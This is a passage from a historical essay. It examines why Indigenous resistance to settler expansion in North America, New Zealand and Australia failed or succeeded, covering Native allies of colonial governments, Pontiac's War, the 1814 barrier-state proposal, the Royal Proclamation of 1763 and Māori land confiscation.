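A dispute over control of territory also led to the battle at Moutoa Island, in the Whanganui River, on 14 May 1864. Pai Mārire followers from the upper river wanted to attack the town of Whanganui. The lower river tribes refused to let them pass, and the two sides, many of them related, agreed to fight on the island. About fifty of the upriver party and about fifteen of their opponents died. Settlers put up a monument to the lower river men for saving the town, but those men were also defending their authority over the river and their trade with the settlers.

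The government came to depend on such allies. Te Ara's *Thomas Porter with kūpapa* reports that the force that first fought Titokowaru had about 150 kūpapa and 770 Europeans. The number of Māori in the force later passed 400. Most of them came from the lower Whanganui under Te Keepa Te Rangihiwinui, whom the British called Major Kemp.

Individuals could also change sides. According to NZHistory, Te Kooti fought for the government against Pai Mārire followers in November 1865, and the government then held him on suspicion of spying. It exiled him to the Chatham Islands without trial, and after escaping in 1868 he became one of its most formidable opponents.

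### Recruiting the Native Police

Officials in Australia recruited Aboriginal men from distant districts for the Native Police. The National Museum of Australia explains that they wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, since a man posted near home might have had to hunt his own relatives. In 1848 the force's first commander, Frederick Walker, recruited 14 troopers from four groups in southern New South Wales, each with its own language. By May 1849 they were in what is now Queensland, hundreds of kilometres away. John Wickham, the police magistrate at Moreton Bay, warned that hostility between Aboriginal groups might make the troopers too harsh.

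We know much less about what the troopers wanted. Burke, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *The Queensland Native Police and Strategies of Recruitment on the Queensland Frontier*, point out that the archives contain none of the troopers' own accounts. The historian Jonathan Richards, writing in the Queensland Historical Atlas, thinks they probably joined for rations, money and women. Regular food and a gun may have been the best offer available to a man whose country settlers had already taken.

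Many troopers did not choose to join. *Recruiting Aboriginal boys and men to the NMP* (Wallis, Burke and colleagues, 2018) describes a boy whom the police seized on his way back from a ceremony. According to a letter in a Brisbane newspaper, officers took a man from his wife on the Lower Herbert River in 1879 and planned to keep him in irons at night on the journey to his post. Another trooper, Jemmy, was taken to Brisbane and put in the force after settlers shot his parents. In the 1870s the government also began shortening the sentences of prisoners who agreed to serve.

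Troopers often ran away. Wallis and Burke, in *Taking French leave*, report that in 1865 the officer Charles Blakeney lost an entire detachment to desertion for the second time. They think desertions on this scale support the view that many men had joined unwillingly. Aboriginal disunity can hardly explain why men whom the police had kidnapped served in the force.

### What the allies gained

| Group | Benefits at the time | Later outcome |
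|---|---|---|
| Black Hoof's Shawnee | Farming aid and yearly payments | Signed a removal treaty in 1831 and left Ohio |
| Choctaw | Pay, and the defeat of Creek rivals | Gave up the last of their land in Mississippi in 1830 |
| Creek allies of the United States | Victory over the Red Sticks | Lost land in 1814 and almost all the rest in the 1830s |
| Te Arawa | Arms, pay and some land confiscated from others | Lost much land through sales and the Native Land Court |
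| Ngāti Porou | Government arms, and no large-scale confiscation | Kept most of their land |
| Lower Whanganui tribes | Control of the lower river | Lost land to sales, which Te Keepa tried to stop in 1880 |
| Native Police troopers | Rations, low wages and sometimes release from prison | No land |

Accommodation ended badly for the North American groups, although it gave some of them two more decades on their land. Black Hoof refused to leave Ohio for as long as he lived. Ngāti Porou did much better, perhaps because few settlers wanted their remote and hilly country. None of these leaders could know how their bargain would turn out, but several could already see what had happened to people who fought.

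### Many peoples

A serious objection to this explanation is that "disunity" assumes there was one people to unite. Few would say Portugal betrayed Europe by siding with Britain against Napoleon. Similarly, a man from the Murrumbidgee River had no obvious duty to strangers in Queensland whose language he didn't speak. Thompson Rivers University notes that the peoples of the Ohio Valley had separate histories and distrusted one another's aims. Some were wary of what Tecumseh's union would mean for their autonomy and heritage.

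The objection is right that these leaders don't deserve blame. A Choctaw leader who kept his people out of a war they would probably lose was doing his job, and so was a Whanganui chief who refused to let an armed party through. But choices that are reasonable for each group can still leave all of them worse off, as Tecumseh argued about land sales. Tenskwatawa preached a common cause, and the founders of the Kīngitanga tried to build a political union on one, so the idea was not invented by later historians. Their plans failed partly because most people's strongest loyalties were to smaller communities.

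### Divided settlers

The settlers won even though they were divided too. In his *Speech to William Henry Harrison* at Vincennes, Tecumseh complained that Harrison set the tribes against one another, while Indians never tried to do the same to white people. In fact the Haudenosaunee, the Iroquois confederacy, had long played European powers off against each other, and there were many quarrels to exploit. In the Treaty of Easton in 1758, Britain gave up its claims in the Ohio Valley in return for the support of thirteen Indigenous nations, which infuriated its own colonists. Less than twenty years later, many of those colonists were at war with Britain. When the United States went to war again in 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militia under federal command.

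The New South Wales government tried to limit the area open to settlement, but squatters took their sheep beyond the boundary, and by the late 1830s the government had given up. Frederick Walker, who had founded the Native Police, became one of its most outspoken critics. In April 1861 he reported an outrage by troopers and their officer in central Queensland. The report went before parliament, according to the Queensland State Archives, but no action followed.

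In New Zealand, Governor Grey and General Cameron fell out badly in early 1865. Grey wanted Cameron to capture Weraroa, a strong pā north of Whanganui. Cameron, who already had doubts about the war, thought an assault would waste lives. He marched past the fort and asked London to relieve him of his command. In July Grey took Weraroa himself, with colonial troops and kūpapa, and Cameron left the country soon afterwards. Many South Island settlers also resented paying for a war in the North Island.

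Settlers could keep taking land despite these quarrels because doing so required little agreement. A squatter who ignored the governor still added to the settled area, as did a family that moved to Ohio without knowing or caring about federal policy. Indigenous nations, by contrast, could keep land from buyers only if every group with a claim refused to sell. Critics of the settlers, such as Walker, who wrote reports, and Cameron, who went home, also seldom fought for the other side.

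### What unity could have changed

A hundred warriors who stay home leave an alliance a hundred men short, but if they join the enemy, the gap between the armies widens by two hundred. Without his Cherokee and Creek allies at Horseshoe Bend, Jackson would still have had far more men than the Red Sticks, but he might not have been able to attack them from behind.

Wider support might have won Tecumseh particular battles. He had 500 warriors left at the Thames, half as many as a year earlier, and a few thousand more could have met Harrison's army on equal terms. But the whole Indigenous population east of the Mississippi was, by rough estimates, not much over 100,000, when the United States had more than seven million people. Ohio alone gained about 350,000 in the 1810s. The alliance of the 1790s had been more united than Tecumseh's, and it still lost to Wayne. Unity might have brought better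 terms and some years of delay, but it's hard to see how it could have kept settlers out of Indiana for good.

New Zealand offers a better case. When Cameron invaded the Waikato in July 1863, he was already short of men to guard his supply road. Auckland lay between the Waikato and the lands of Ngāpuhi, the largest tribe, and many Ngāpuhi leaders backed the government. If they had instead attacked from the north while the Kīngitanga raided from the south, Cameron could hardly have protected both the town and the road. British ministers might have sent even more regiments, but they were already tired of paying for the war and might have told Grey to negotiate.

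Richards thinks Europeans would probably not have colonised all of Queensland in five or six decades without Indigenous help, above all from the Native Police. Aboriginal troopers could track people through scrub where Europeans could not, and the government paid them far less. In *Archaeological Insights into Asymmetrical Warfare on the Queensland Frontier*, Pagels, Burke and Wallis (2024) count at least 150 Native Police camps over the life of the force and see them as evidence of how long Aboriginal people resisted. If all Aboriginal men had been able to refuse service, the colony would have had to hire white police at higher wages or hold back its settlers, who had already ignored one boundary.

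## The case for lost allies: Pontiac's War and the end of imperial rivalry

Tecumseh was on his way to collect powder and lead from the British when the War of 1812 began. No Indigenous nation around the Great Lakes could make gunpowder, so gun owners there depended on a colonial power for it. As long as two powers wanted a nation's friendship, it had a choice of suppliers.

On one view, Indigenous nations had stayed independent because they could choose between rival empires. Those empires had to win them over with arms, trade and respect, while a single empire could dictate to them. If this is right, the nations might have kept much more of their land, even without being more numerous or united, had France stayed in North America after 1763 or Britain kept backing them after 1814.

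### The middle ground

The historian Richard White gave the period of rivalry its best-known name in *The Middle Ground* (1991), a study of the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815. He used the term for both the region and a way of dealing with strangers that developed there. The French and their Indigenous neighbours needed each other for trade and war, but neither could force the other to obey. They had to find arrangements that made sense to both, often through useful misunderstandings of each other's customs.

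Murder was a typical problem. French law required the killer's death, but Great Lakes peoples usually expected his relatives to "cover the dead" with gifts to the victim's family. In some cases, both sides were satisfied when the killer's people handed him over and the French commander then pardoned him. The nations also called the French governor their father. The French expected a father to be obeyed, but the Great Lakes nations expected him to be generous and settle quarrels.

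The French presence was light, with only about twenty small posts and missions before 1760, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. French officers at these posts gave guns, powder, knives, cloth and tobacco to village chiefs, who passed them on to their followers. Chiefs gained standing by giving generously, so they had good reason to keep up the alliance. Smiths at the posts also repaired guns, which were useless once a lock or spring broke.

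Indigenous nations saw these gifts partly as an annual payment for letting Europeans occupy land the nations had never given up (Conn 2020, *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America*).

Imperial rivalry also put Indigenous people in danger. In the late 1740s, when French goods became expensive, some of the Miami moved closer to British traders and founded the town of Pickawillany, in what is now Ohio. In 1752 a French officer led 240 Canadians and Odawa in an attack that destroyed the town. The *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* entry "Pontiac" suggests that he may have been among them.

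### Amherst's savings

Montreal surrendered to the British in September 1760, and British soldiers took over the French posts. In *The Uprising*, a 2024 podcast episode from R2 Studios, the historian Fred Anderson says many people around the Great Lakes thought the French would return because they always had before. The Ojibwe chief Minavavana reportedly told a British trader in 1761, "although you have conquered the French, you have not yet conquered us". The trader published the speech nearly fifty years later, so the wording may be his own.

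The British commander-in-chief, Jeffery Amherst, thought gifts were bribes and wanted to save money after an expensive war. In 1761 he ordered his officers to stop giving gifts in return for good behaviour. He also restricted sales of gunpowder and lead, confined trade to the posts and banned rum. William Johnson, who managed Britain's relations with the northern nations, thought the order so unwise that he said nothing about it at a peace conference in Detroit that September, and gave out gifts anyway.

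Amherst also had a military reason for restricting powder. The Cherokee, former British allies, had just fought a war against Britain in the south and had failed largely because they ran short of powder. Amherst hoped that preventing the northern nations from stockpiling powder would leave them unable to fight. Mount Vernon, the museum at George Washington's estate, quotes Amherst's view that the only way to treat them was "to keep them in a proper subjection".

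Hunters at Detroit were seriously short of powder and lead by the spring of 1762. They needed ammunition to feed their families and to get the skins they traded for everything else. Fur prices were also falling, and a hunter who thought a British trader was cheating him could no longer take his furs to the French. In December George Croghan, Johnson's deputy, warned that the Lenape took the ban on powder as a sign that Britain was preparing to attack them. Amherst received the warning but kept his policy. Only about 500 of his roughly 8,000 soldiers in North America were in the region where war was about to begin.

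### Neolin's answer to dependence

Neolin, a Lenape prophet, began preaching around 1761. He wanted his listeners to reduce their trade with Europeans gradually and eventually hunt with bows again. People who could hunt with bows would not need any empire's gunpowder, so the loss of the French would matter much less. But relearning the skill would take years, and the people who went to war in 1763 fought with guns.

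It is unclear whether Neolin rejected all Europeans or only the British. His best-known teaching survives in a speech that Pontiac gave near Detroit on 27 April 1763. America in Class' *Pontiac's Speech to an Ottawa, Potawatomi, and Huron Audience, 1763* (2012) points out that the teaching passed from Neolin's Lenape through Pontiac's Odawa and a French notary's notes into English. Pontiac may have changed the message because he wanted the French back. Conn thinks Pontiac was a sincere disciple who also hoped a war would persuade the French to return.

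### Eight forts in five weeks

The uprising began at Detroit. On 7 May Pontiac entered the fort with about 300 men carrying weapons hidden under their clothes. An informer had warned the commander, Henry Gladwin, so he had his whole garrison under arms. Pontiac left without giving the signal to attack, and two days later he began a siege.

Elsewhere the same kind of trick worked. The dates and garrison sizes below are approximate, and sources differ by a few days.

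| Fort | Date in 1763 | Soldiers | How it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandusky | 16 May | 15 | Wyandot men entered for a council and attacked |
| St Joseph | 25 May | 15 | Potawatomi men did the same |
| Miami | 27 May | 10 | Miami fighters lured the commander out and shot him, and his men surrendered |
| Ouiatenon | 1 June | 20 | Wea, Kickapoo and Mascouten men seized the soldiers at a council |
| Michilimackinac | 2 June | 35 | Ojibwe players chased a ball through the gate and took weapons that women had smuggled in |
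| Venango | 16 June | 12 | Seneca fighters got inside and killed the garrison |
| Le Boeuf | 18 June | 12 | Most of the garrison escaped from an attack |
| Presque Isle | 20 June | 30–60 | The garrison surrendered after two days |

The British abandoned a ninth fort, in what is now Wisconsin. On 20 June, when nearly all of these posts had been lost, Amherst wrote to the governor of Maryland that he trusted the attackers could make no headway against Detroit or Fort Pitt. The letter is in the Maryland State Archives.

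He was right about those two forts, which were larger and ready for an attack. Surprise had worked elsewhere because Indigenous visitors went in and out of small posts every day. The attackers needed artillery of their own against a closed gate and cannon, and only a European ally could supply it. People in Pontiac's village knew this because thirty of them had gone with the French army in 1757 to Fort William Henry, in New York, where French siege guns forced a large British garrison to surrender in less than a week.

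Historians no longer think Pontiac planned all these attacks. Most of the Ohio nations joined the war weeks after he did, probably because they had heard about Detroit. He directly commanded only the besiegers there, about 870 warriors by early June.

### The siege of Detroit

Pontiac tried to starve the garrison and looked for help from the French. At the end of May an Odawa party surprised a British convoy on Lake Erie bringing 96 men and 139 barrels of provisions, and captured 46 of the men. Pontiac made the French farmers around the fort write to Pierre-Joseph Neyon de Villiers, who commanded Fort de Chartres in the Illinois country, to ask for support. The farmers added a note saying that the Indians had forced them to write.

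The alliance began to weaken in July. News had arrived of the treaty ending the war between Britain and France, and on 6 July the Potawatomi and some of the Huron left Pontiac. On 25 July a messenger reported that Neyon would not send troops. Four days later 260 British soldiers reached Detroit by boat under cover of fog. Their commander, James Dalyell, led most of them out at night to surprise Pontiac's camp. Canadians had warned Pontiac, and his men ambushed the column at a bridge, killed Dalyell and drove the survivors back to the fort.

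Pontiac had won a battle, but the fort was no closer to surrender. Two armed British ships kept bringing food and ammunition across the lake, and his warriors could not stop them. He could have ordered a mass assault, but his followers thought the losses would be too high.

In October most of the remaining Ojibwe and Odawa left for their winter hunting grounds. On 29 October a messenger brought a letter from Neyon, written under pressure from Amherst, announcing that the French and British kings had made peace. Neyon told the nations that attacking the British would now make France their enemy, and promised plentiful ammunition and other goods once they stopped fighting. Two days later Pontiac wrote to Gladwin that his young men had buried their hatchets.

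### Was it the powder?

After the siege, Gladwin wrote to Amherst predicting that by spring the nations would be so short of powder that they would not fight again. He advised Amherst to make peace, since British troops could not catch them and a longer war would ruin the fur trade.

His letter is good evidence of a general shortage, but it doesn't show that the besiegers had run out. They had fought for more than five months, partly with what they took from forts, traders and convoys. In early September they attacked and nearly captured one of the supply ships. Later that month Seneca, Odawa and Ojibwe fighters destroyed a supply train near Niagara and killed more than 70 soldiers and drivers, the worst British loss in any battle of the war.

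Powder probably mattered most because it limited how long the siege could last. The besiegers needed it to hunt for their families in winter, and whatever they fired at the fort left less for that. French supplies might have let them do both, but without them the siege had to succeed before the hunting season, and it didn't. Most of the besiegers had therefore left before Neyon's letter arrived, so the letter mainly affected Pontiac himself.

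The letter also helped the garrison, because local Canadians agreed to sell it 8,000 pounds of badly needed wheat after hearing that the peace was final. If they had refused, Gladwin would have had a much harder winter, even without a siege.

### Fort Pitt and the blankets

Fort Pitt stood where Pittsburgh is now. Lenape, Shawnee and other fighters attacked it on 22 June, when more than 500 people were crowded inside, including over 200 women and children. Smallpox had already broken out there.

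Two days later Lenape representatives came to advise the garrison to leave while it could. The commander, Simeon Ecuyer, refused, and his officers gave the representatives two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. William Trent, who led the fort's militia, wrote in his journal, "I hope it will have the desired effect." The army later reimbursed him for the items. Amherst proposed spreading smallpox the same way in a letter to Colonel Henry Bouquet, who was preparing to relieve the fort, apparently without knowing the garrison had already tried it.

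The blankets were certainly meant to spread smallpox, but historians disagree about whether they did. The disease did spread among the Lenape and their neighbours that year, and Elizabeth Fenn argued in *Biological Warfare in Eighteenth-Century North America* (2000) that circumstantial evidence points to the blankets. Philip Ranlet disagreed the same year, noting that the chiefs who had handled them were in good health a month later. Reports of smallpox in the region also predate the meeting, and people catch it from one another far more easily than from cloth. The gift did not end the siege, which went on for more than five weeks afterwards.

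The besiegers left in early August to intercept Bouquet, who was marching from eastern Pennsylvania with about 460 men. They attacked him on 5 August near Bushy Run, about 25 miles from the fort, and had surrounded his force by nightfall. The next day Bouquet had two companies pretend to retreat. When the warriors rushed forward, those companies struck them from the side and drove them off.

At Bushy Run, Bouquet lost about a quarter of his men and most of his horses, and had to destroy much of the food he was bringing. He reached Fort Pitt and ended the siege, but his force was too weak to go further west that year. Church bells rang in Philadelphia and earlier historians called the battle a great victory, but raids on the Pennsylvania and Virginia frontiers continued into 1764.

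Nobody knows how many colonists died in the war. Conn gives about 400 soldiers and 2,000 settlers, and The Canadian Encyclopedia gives a total of about 2,500. The settler figure comes from a guess Croghan made in London that included captives as well as the dead. Mount Vernon's estimate of over 500 civilians is probably closer.

### The search for a French army

London recalled Amherst in August 1763. His successor, Thomas Gage, sent two expeditions west the following year. John Bradstreet took about 1,200 men by boat to Detroit, where he made an unauthorised treaty declaring the local nations subjects of the British king. According to a summary by the textbook publisher Macmillan, Johnson wrote to Gage that the nations had not understood this language and would never have accepted it. Bouquet marched into Ohio with 1,150 men and demanded the return of all captives. He got more than 200,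 many of whom had Lenape or Shawnee families by then.

Pontiac was still looking for an ally in April 1764, when he went to Fort de Chartres and asked Neyon to reinforce his "army at Detroit". Neyon replied that the French and British were now at peace. The following winter, the Shawnee chief Charlot Kaské, speaking for more than 40 villages, asked French officials in New Orleans for help, and they also refused. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, these officials were obeying new orders from Versailles and had nothing to gain by encouraging a war.

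In April 1765 British and French officers met Pontiac together and persuaded him that he had no reason to continue fighting. The Lenape and Shawnee had made peace, and France had given up the Illinois country. That summer he agreed to terms with Croghan, on condition that Britain not claim the land just because it had taken over the French forts, since the French had only been tenants. He made a final peace with Johnson at Oswego, on Lake Ontario, in July 1766.

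### A war before the settlers came

In *War under Heaven* (2002), Gregory Evans Dowd argued that most of the nations that fought did so more because British officers treated them as conquered people than because settlers were taking their land. According to Shannon's review of the book, *A Redesigned Pontiac for the Twenty-First Century*, Dowd also thinks Britain gave up on the war more than it won it. Britain was occupied with a political crisis in the colonies and never settled the grievances that had started the fighting.

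Conn's account of the Lenape qualifies the point about land. Connecticut settlers were moving into Pennsylvania's Wyoming Valley, where the Lenape leader Teedyuscung had resisted them. He died in a suspicious house fire in April 1763, and settlers arrived within weeks. Others followed the army's new road to Fort Pitt. The Lenape and Shawnee had already lost land to colonists further east and could see it happening again. Dowd's argument fits the Great Lakes and the Illinois country much better, because very few British settlers had reached either.

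If he is right about those regions, settler numbers cannot explain the outcome of the war there, which makes it an unusually clear test of how much an ally mattered. The nations took eight forts without French help, but they could not take the two strongest or keep an army together through the winter. With French guns and powder, they might have done both.

Yet the nations got tolerable terms with no rival empire behind them. Mount Vernon gives three reasons the war ended: the lack of French aid, the threat that the Haudenosaunee would join the British, and British promises to respect the nations' own understanding of their alliances. It considers the promises the most important. Britain made them because fighting in the interior was slow, expensive and unlikely to end in conquest. This suggests that distance and armed resistance could restrain an empire even without a rival, at least until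 settlers arrived in large numbers.

### Britain as the new ally

Rivalry returned when the American colonies rebelled in 1775. Britain had a reason to seek the support of the Indigenous nations it had treated as conquered, and it gave them arms, powder and food from Detroit and other posts. But in the peace of 1783 it handed the United States the land south of the Great Lakes without consulting those nations.

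British officers kept the posts for another thirteen years and went on supplying the confederacy that destroyed St Clair's army. After the battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, warriors fleeing Wayne's army reached a nearby British fort, but its commander shut the gates on them because he did not want to start a war with the United States. That November Britain signed a treaty promising to give up the posts. Losing its supplier did the confederacy more lasting harm than the battle.

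In the War of 1812, the Indigenous nations again had an ally, the British. With British cannon, Tecumseh and Brock took Detroit in a day, after Pontiac had failed to take it in a siege of more than five months. The American commander's fear of the warriors also contributed a lot to the surrender.

### The barrier state at Ghent

Peace talks began at Ghent, in present-day Belgium, in August 1814. The British negotiators insisted that any treaty include their Indigenous allies and give them a permanent territory that neither Britain nor the United States could buy. Historians call the plan a barrier or buffer state, because it would also have protected Canada from American attack. The negotiators suggested the boundary of 1795 as a starting point, which would have kept north-western Ohio, nearly all of Indiana and the country west to the Mississippi out of American hands.

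Albert Gallatin, an American negotiator, asked what would happen to the perhaps 100,000 settlers already living there. William Adams, on the British side, answered that they would have to fend for themselves. The Americans refused to discuss the plan further.

By October Britain had dropped the demand. Its ministers were tired of war and did not want to prolong this one over their allies' land. They were also in a weak position to insist, because the Americans had held Detroit and Lake Erie since 1813.

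Article IX of the treaty, signed on 24 December, was all that remained. The United States promised to make peace with the nations it was still fighting and to restore the "possessions, rights, and privileges" they had had in 1811. Britain made the same promise for its side. The article named no nation or boundary and provided no means of enforcement. Even if the United States had carried it out fully, the land Harrison bought at Fort Wayne in 1809 would have stayed American.

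The Creek were the first to test Article IX. Edward Nicolls, a British officer in Florida, told them that it entitled them to get back the land Jackson had taken. American officials replied that the article didn't apply because the Creek had made peace before the treaty. The British government would not risk another war over the land, and the United States kept it.

In the north, the United States signed peace treaties in 1815 that formally restored Indigenous nations to their position in 1811, and then resumed buying land. It bought most of central Indiana in 1818. The Wyandot, the last nation to leave Ohio, went west in 1843.

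### Peoples without a second empire

Māori and Aboriginal peoples never had this kind of choice. French ships visited both New Zealand and Australia, and a small French settlement began at Akaroa, in the South Island, in 1840, as Britain was taking control of New Zealand. France did not challenge British rule. The closest the Kīngitanga came to foreign support was a printing press that an Austrian archduke gave to two Māori who had travelled to Vienna. The Kīngitanga used it to publish its own newspaper.

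When war came, the colonial government could restrict the private sales that had armed Māori. In Australia, no foreign power supplied Aboriginal fighters. The loss of an ally therefore cannot explain either defeat, although the lack of one may have made both more likely. Māori fought the British army to a standstill several times without outside help. The Great Lakes nations seldom did as well against the United States after 1794, even with British support.

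### Could an ally have stopped settlement?

France might easily have kept Canada. According to R2 Studios, British politicians debated whether to return it in exchange for a more profitable French colony, such as the sugar island of Martinique. If they had, the Odawa could still have bought French gunpowder in 1763. Raids by France's Indigenous allies had already driven thousands of settlers out of western Pennsylvania and Virginia in the 1750s, so such an alliance could stop settlement for a time.

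Stopping settler expansion for good would have been much harder. New France had about 70,000 colonists when it fell, compared with roughly 1.6 million people in the British colonies. Britain relied on its navy and regular regiments to take Canada, but the colonies gave it men, food and a strong reason to fight. Settler numbers therefore helped end the imperial rivalry, and if France had kept Canada in the Seven Years' War, it might still have lost it in the next one.

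Allies also had their own interests. France in 1763 and Britain in 1783, 1794 and 1814 made peace when it suited them, and none of these treaties gave Indigenous nations a territory closed to settlers. Britain had supported a barrier state mainly to protect Canada, and it was buying Indigenous land in Upper Canada, now Ontario, for its own settlers.

If Britain had held out for the barrier state, it would also have needed soldiers to keep Americans out for as long as there was cheap land inside it. In the 1760s, Britain had failed to keep its own subjects behind a line along the Appalachians, when there were far fewer of them. Continued British support would probably have slowed the land purchases after 1815, perhaps by decades, since an Indigenous nation with a supply of gunpowder could refuse to sell and expect to be taken seriously. But Britain would have been much less likely to fight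 the United States again to protect that refusal.

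## What resistance won, and what counts as failure

Some historians think "failure" is the wrong word for what Indigenous resistance achieved, because fighting delayed the loss of some peoples' land by a few decades. If British support had done the same in the Great Lakes country, many Shawnee and Potawatomi could have lived out their lives on their own land.

### The Indigenous continent

Pekka Hämäläinen, a Finnish historian at Oxford, makes the boldest version of this argument. According to a review of his *Lakota America* in *Reviews in History*, late twentieth-century specialists tended to portray Indigenous Americans as heroic underdogs who in the end did little more than survive. Hämäläinen's books instead describe their growth and power.

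Hämäläinen argues in *Colonial America Is a Myth*, an essay adapted from his book *Indigenous Continent* (2022), that by 1776 European powers claimed nearly all of North America but Indigenous peoples controlled it. Even Indigenous defeats could hold settlers back. The New England colonists won King Philip's War in the 1670s, but they lost 600 soldiers, about a tenth of their strength, and did not reoccupy their pre-war borders until 1700. Hämäläinen dates the peak of Indigenous power to the mid to late nineteenth century. By then the Comanche lived partly off what they extracted from Mexico, and the Lakota repeatedly stopped American expansion on the northern plains.

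The Lakota have the best claim to an outright victory. In 1868, after two years of war, the US army abandoned three forts on a trail through their hunting grounds, and a treaty reserved the Black Hills, in present-day South Dakota, for them. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress took the hills in 1877, less than a year after the Lakota and their allies defeated George Custer at Little Bighorn.

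Many of Hämäläinen's critics object to his describing the Comanche and Lakota as empires. Duck of Minerva's *What's at Stake in the Indigenous Empire Debate* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a strong central authority makes different bargains with different subject peoples and gives local rulers their powers. The Comanche and Lakota were powerful but decentralised, so they were closer to confederacies. This criticism doesn't undermine Hämäläinen's claim about land, because a confederacy can also keep settlers out.

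Ned Blackhawk, a Western Shoshone historian, raised a more damaging objection in a review that History News Network carried as *Pekka Hamalainen's Ambitious Book Reinforces Some Old Myths*. He thought Hämäläinen played down the effects of colonisation and repeated the old story of Indigenous decline. The Ojibwe writer David Treuer, in a review that Bunk excerpted as *Do We Have the History of Native Americans Backward?*, made the related point that the book still follows the settlers from east to west.

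Blackhawk and Treuer are right that the story still ends in loss, and the Lakota victory of 1868 did not help the Shawnee, who had left Ohio a generation earlier. But Hämäläinen is right that this ending can hide long periods when settlers gave way.

### Four gains

Indigenous peoples also made gains from the wars in the Great Lakes, New Zealand and Australia, though fighting was seldom the only cause. The durations below are approximate.

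| Gain | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary in the Royal Proclamation of 1763 | 5 years on its first line, 20 in all | Land purchases in 1768, then Britain's surrender of the region in 1783 |
| Peace without confiscation in northern New Zealand, 1846 | 20 years | Crown purchases and the Native Land Court |
| Self-government in the King Country, from 1864 | 20 years | The railway, the Land Court and government purchases |
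| Delayed settlement in northern Australia | From a few years to more than a century | Pastoral stations, police and missions, though Aboriginal people kept some districts |

### The Royal Proclamation

King George III issued the Royal Proclamation on 7 October 1763, while Pontiac was still besieging Detroit. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Royal Proclamation of 1763* reproduces the text. The Proclamation forbade colonial governors to grant land beyond the sources of the rivers flowing into the Atlantic, a line that roughly followed the Appalachians. It reserved the country to the west for Indigenous nations and ordered settlers already there to leave. It also banned private purchases of Indigenous land. If a nation within the colonies wanted to sell, only the Crown could normally buy, and only at a public assembly of the sellers.

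Pontiac's War was only part of the reason Britain promised a boundary. Britain had made a similar promise at Easton in 1758, and ministers were already planning the boundary when news of the war made them hurry.

They also conceded little in principle. The king reserved the land under his "Sovereignty, Protection, and Dominion", and the ban on grants applied only "for the present, and until Our further Pleasure be known". The same document promised free land to veterans of the recent war, from 50 acres for a private to 5,000 for a senior officer, which gave more people a reason to want new land opened to settlement. George Washington, who was looking for western land himself, privately called the ban a temporary expedient to quiet the Indians.

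The line moved west within five years. At Fort Stanwix, New York, in 1768, William Johnson bought a vast area south of the Ohio River, including much of present-day Kentucky, from the Haudenosaunee. They claimed this land but made little use of it. The Shawnee hunted there and had not agreed to the sale. Agreements with the Cherokee also moved the southern part of the line. In 1772 the British army abandoned Fort Pitt to save money, leaving few soldiers in the region to remove squatters.

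The Proclamation's rules on buying land lasted much longer in Canada. They became the basis for treaty-making there, and the Constitution Act of 1982 still refers to the Proclamation.

### Peace in the north

Hōne Heke and Kawiti lost no land for fighting the British in northern New Zealand. Governor Grey pardoned them in January 1846, soon after the British occupied Ruapekapeka. Heke and his followers had cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka (now Russell) four times because they saw it as a symbol of the chiefs' loss of authority. Grey never put it back. Ngāpuhi raised a new one in 1858, on the initiative of Kawiti's son.

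For some years afterwards the government interfered little in Ngāpuhi affairs, but it went on buying land, and from 1865 the Native Land Court made sales easier. By 1898 Ngāpuhi were clearly subject to the government's law. When some Māori in Hokianga refused to pay a dog tax that year, the government sent more than a hundred troops and arrested the leaders.

### The New Zealand Settlements Act

Grey treated the Waikato differently. On 3 December 1863, two weeks after the battle of Rangiriri, he signed the New Zealand Settlements Act. If the government decided that a tribe, or a considerable number of its members, had rebelled since the start of that year, it could declare the tribe's district subject to the Act and take land there for settlement.

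Meeting Place's *Raupatu and Remembrance* (2019) argues that confiscation, or raupatu, was part of the invasion plan from the beginning. Grey and his ministers had worked out the scheme before the army crossed the Mangatāwhiri in July, and by August they were recruiting men to fight in return for a share of the land. These military settlers would hold the conquered districts, and sales of the remaining land would pay for the war.

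The government took more than 3.4 million acres under the Act, about an eighth of the North Island. Most of this land was in Waikato and Taranaki, but the government also applied the Act around Tauranga, in the eastern Bay of Plenty and in part of Hawke's Bay. The Waikato tribes lost almost all their land and Ngāti Hauā, another Kīngitanga tribe, lost about a third of theirs, according to NZHistory. The government also took land from Māori who had fought on its side or stayed neutral, despite repeated promises that their land would be safe. They could apply to a Compensation Court, but it gave them only a fraction as much land as they had lost, often in a different place.

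The confiscation scheme failed to pay for the war. Much of the land was mountain or swamp that nobody would buy, and many of the military settlers sold their farms cheaply and left. The government minister Donald McLean admitted in 1869 that confiscation had been an "expensive mistake". But the scheme's financial failure did not get Māori their land back. In the Waikato, speculators, including two politicians who had promoted the scheme, bought many of the military settlers' farms.

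### The King Country

The British advance stopped at the Pūniu River, south of the last battlefields in the Waikato. King Tāwhiao and many of his people took refuge beyond the river, in the territory of Ngāti Maniapoto. Ngāti Maniapoto declared the river an aukati, a boundary that outsiders could not cross without permission. Settlers called the land beyond it the King Country. Its Māori name is Te Rohe Pōtae, "the area of the hat".

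The boundary held for about twenty years. According to Te Ara's *King Country region*, Māori expelled or killed a few Europeans who crossed it without permission, and the government confiscated no Ngāti Maniapoto land. Te Kooti, whom the government had hunted for years, lived safely behind the boundary from 1873. People there still traded with the towns on the other side, and some moved closer to the boundary to do so.

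The government did not invade the rough hill country partly because it was already in debt and a campaign there would have cost a great deal. The Kīngitanga had lost the Waikato but could still have made another campaign expensive, so its earlier fighting probably helped protect its remaining land.

By the early 1880s the government wanted to build a railway through the district, and Ngāti Maniapoto wanted to lease land to settlers without losing it. In 1883 they and three neighbouring tribes petitioned Parliament to keep the Native Land Court out and to make their land impossible to sell. They said they could live without roads, railways or courts, "but we cannot live without our lands". Parliament refused both requests. Ngāti Maniapoto agreed to the railway in 1885, after the government gave them a series of assurances, many of which it later broke.

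The Land Court held its first hearing in the district in 1886, and from 1890 government agents bought shares from individual owners. The government had made itself the only legal buyer, which kept prices low. One agent wrote that two sellers rode twelve miles to see him at night so that their neighbours would not find out. The Waitangi Tribunal (2018) found that more than 640,000 acres, a third of the district, passed out of Māori ownership between 1890 and 1905. Ngāti Maniapoto had kept out an army and the confiscation that followed it, but they could not stop their own members from selling.

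### Delay without treaties in Australia

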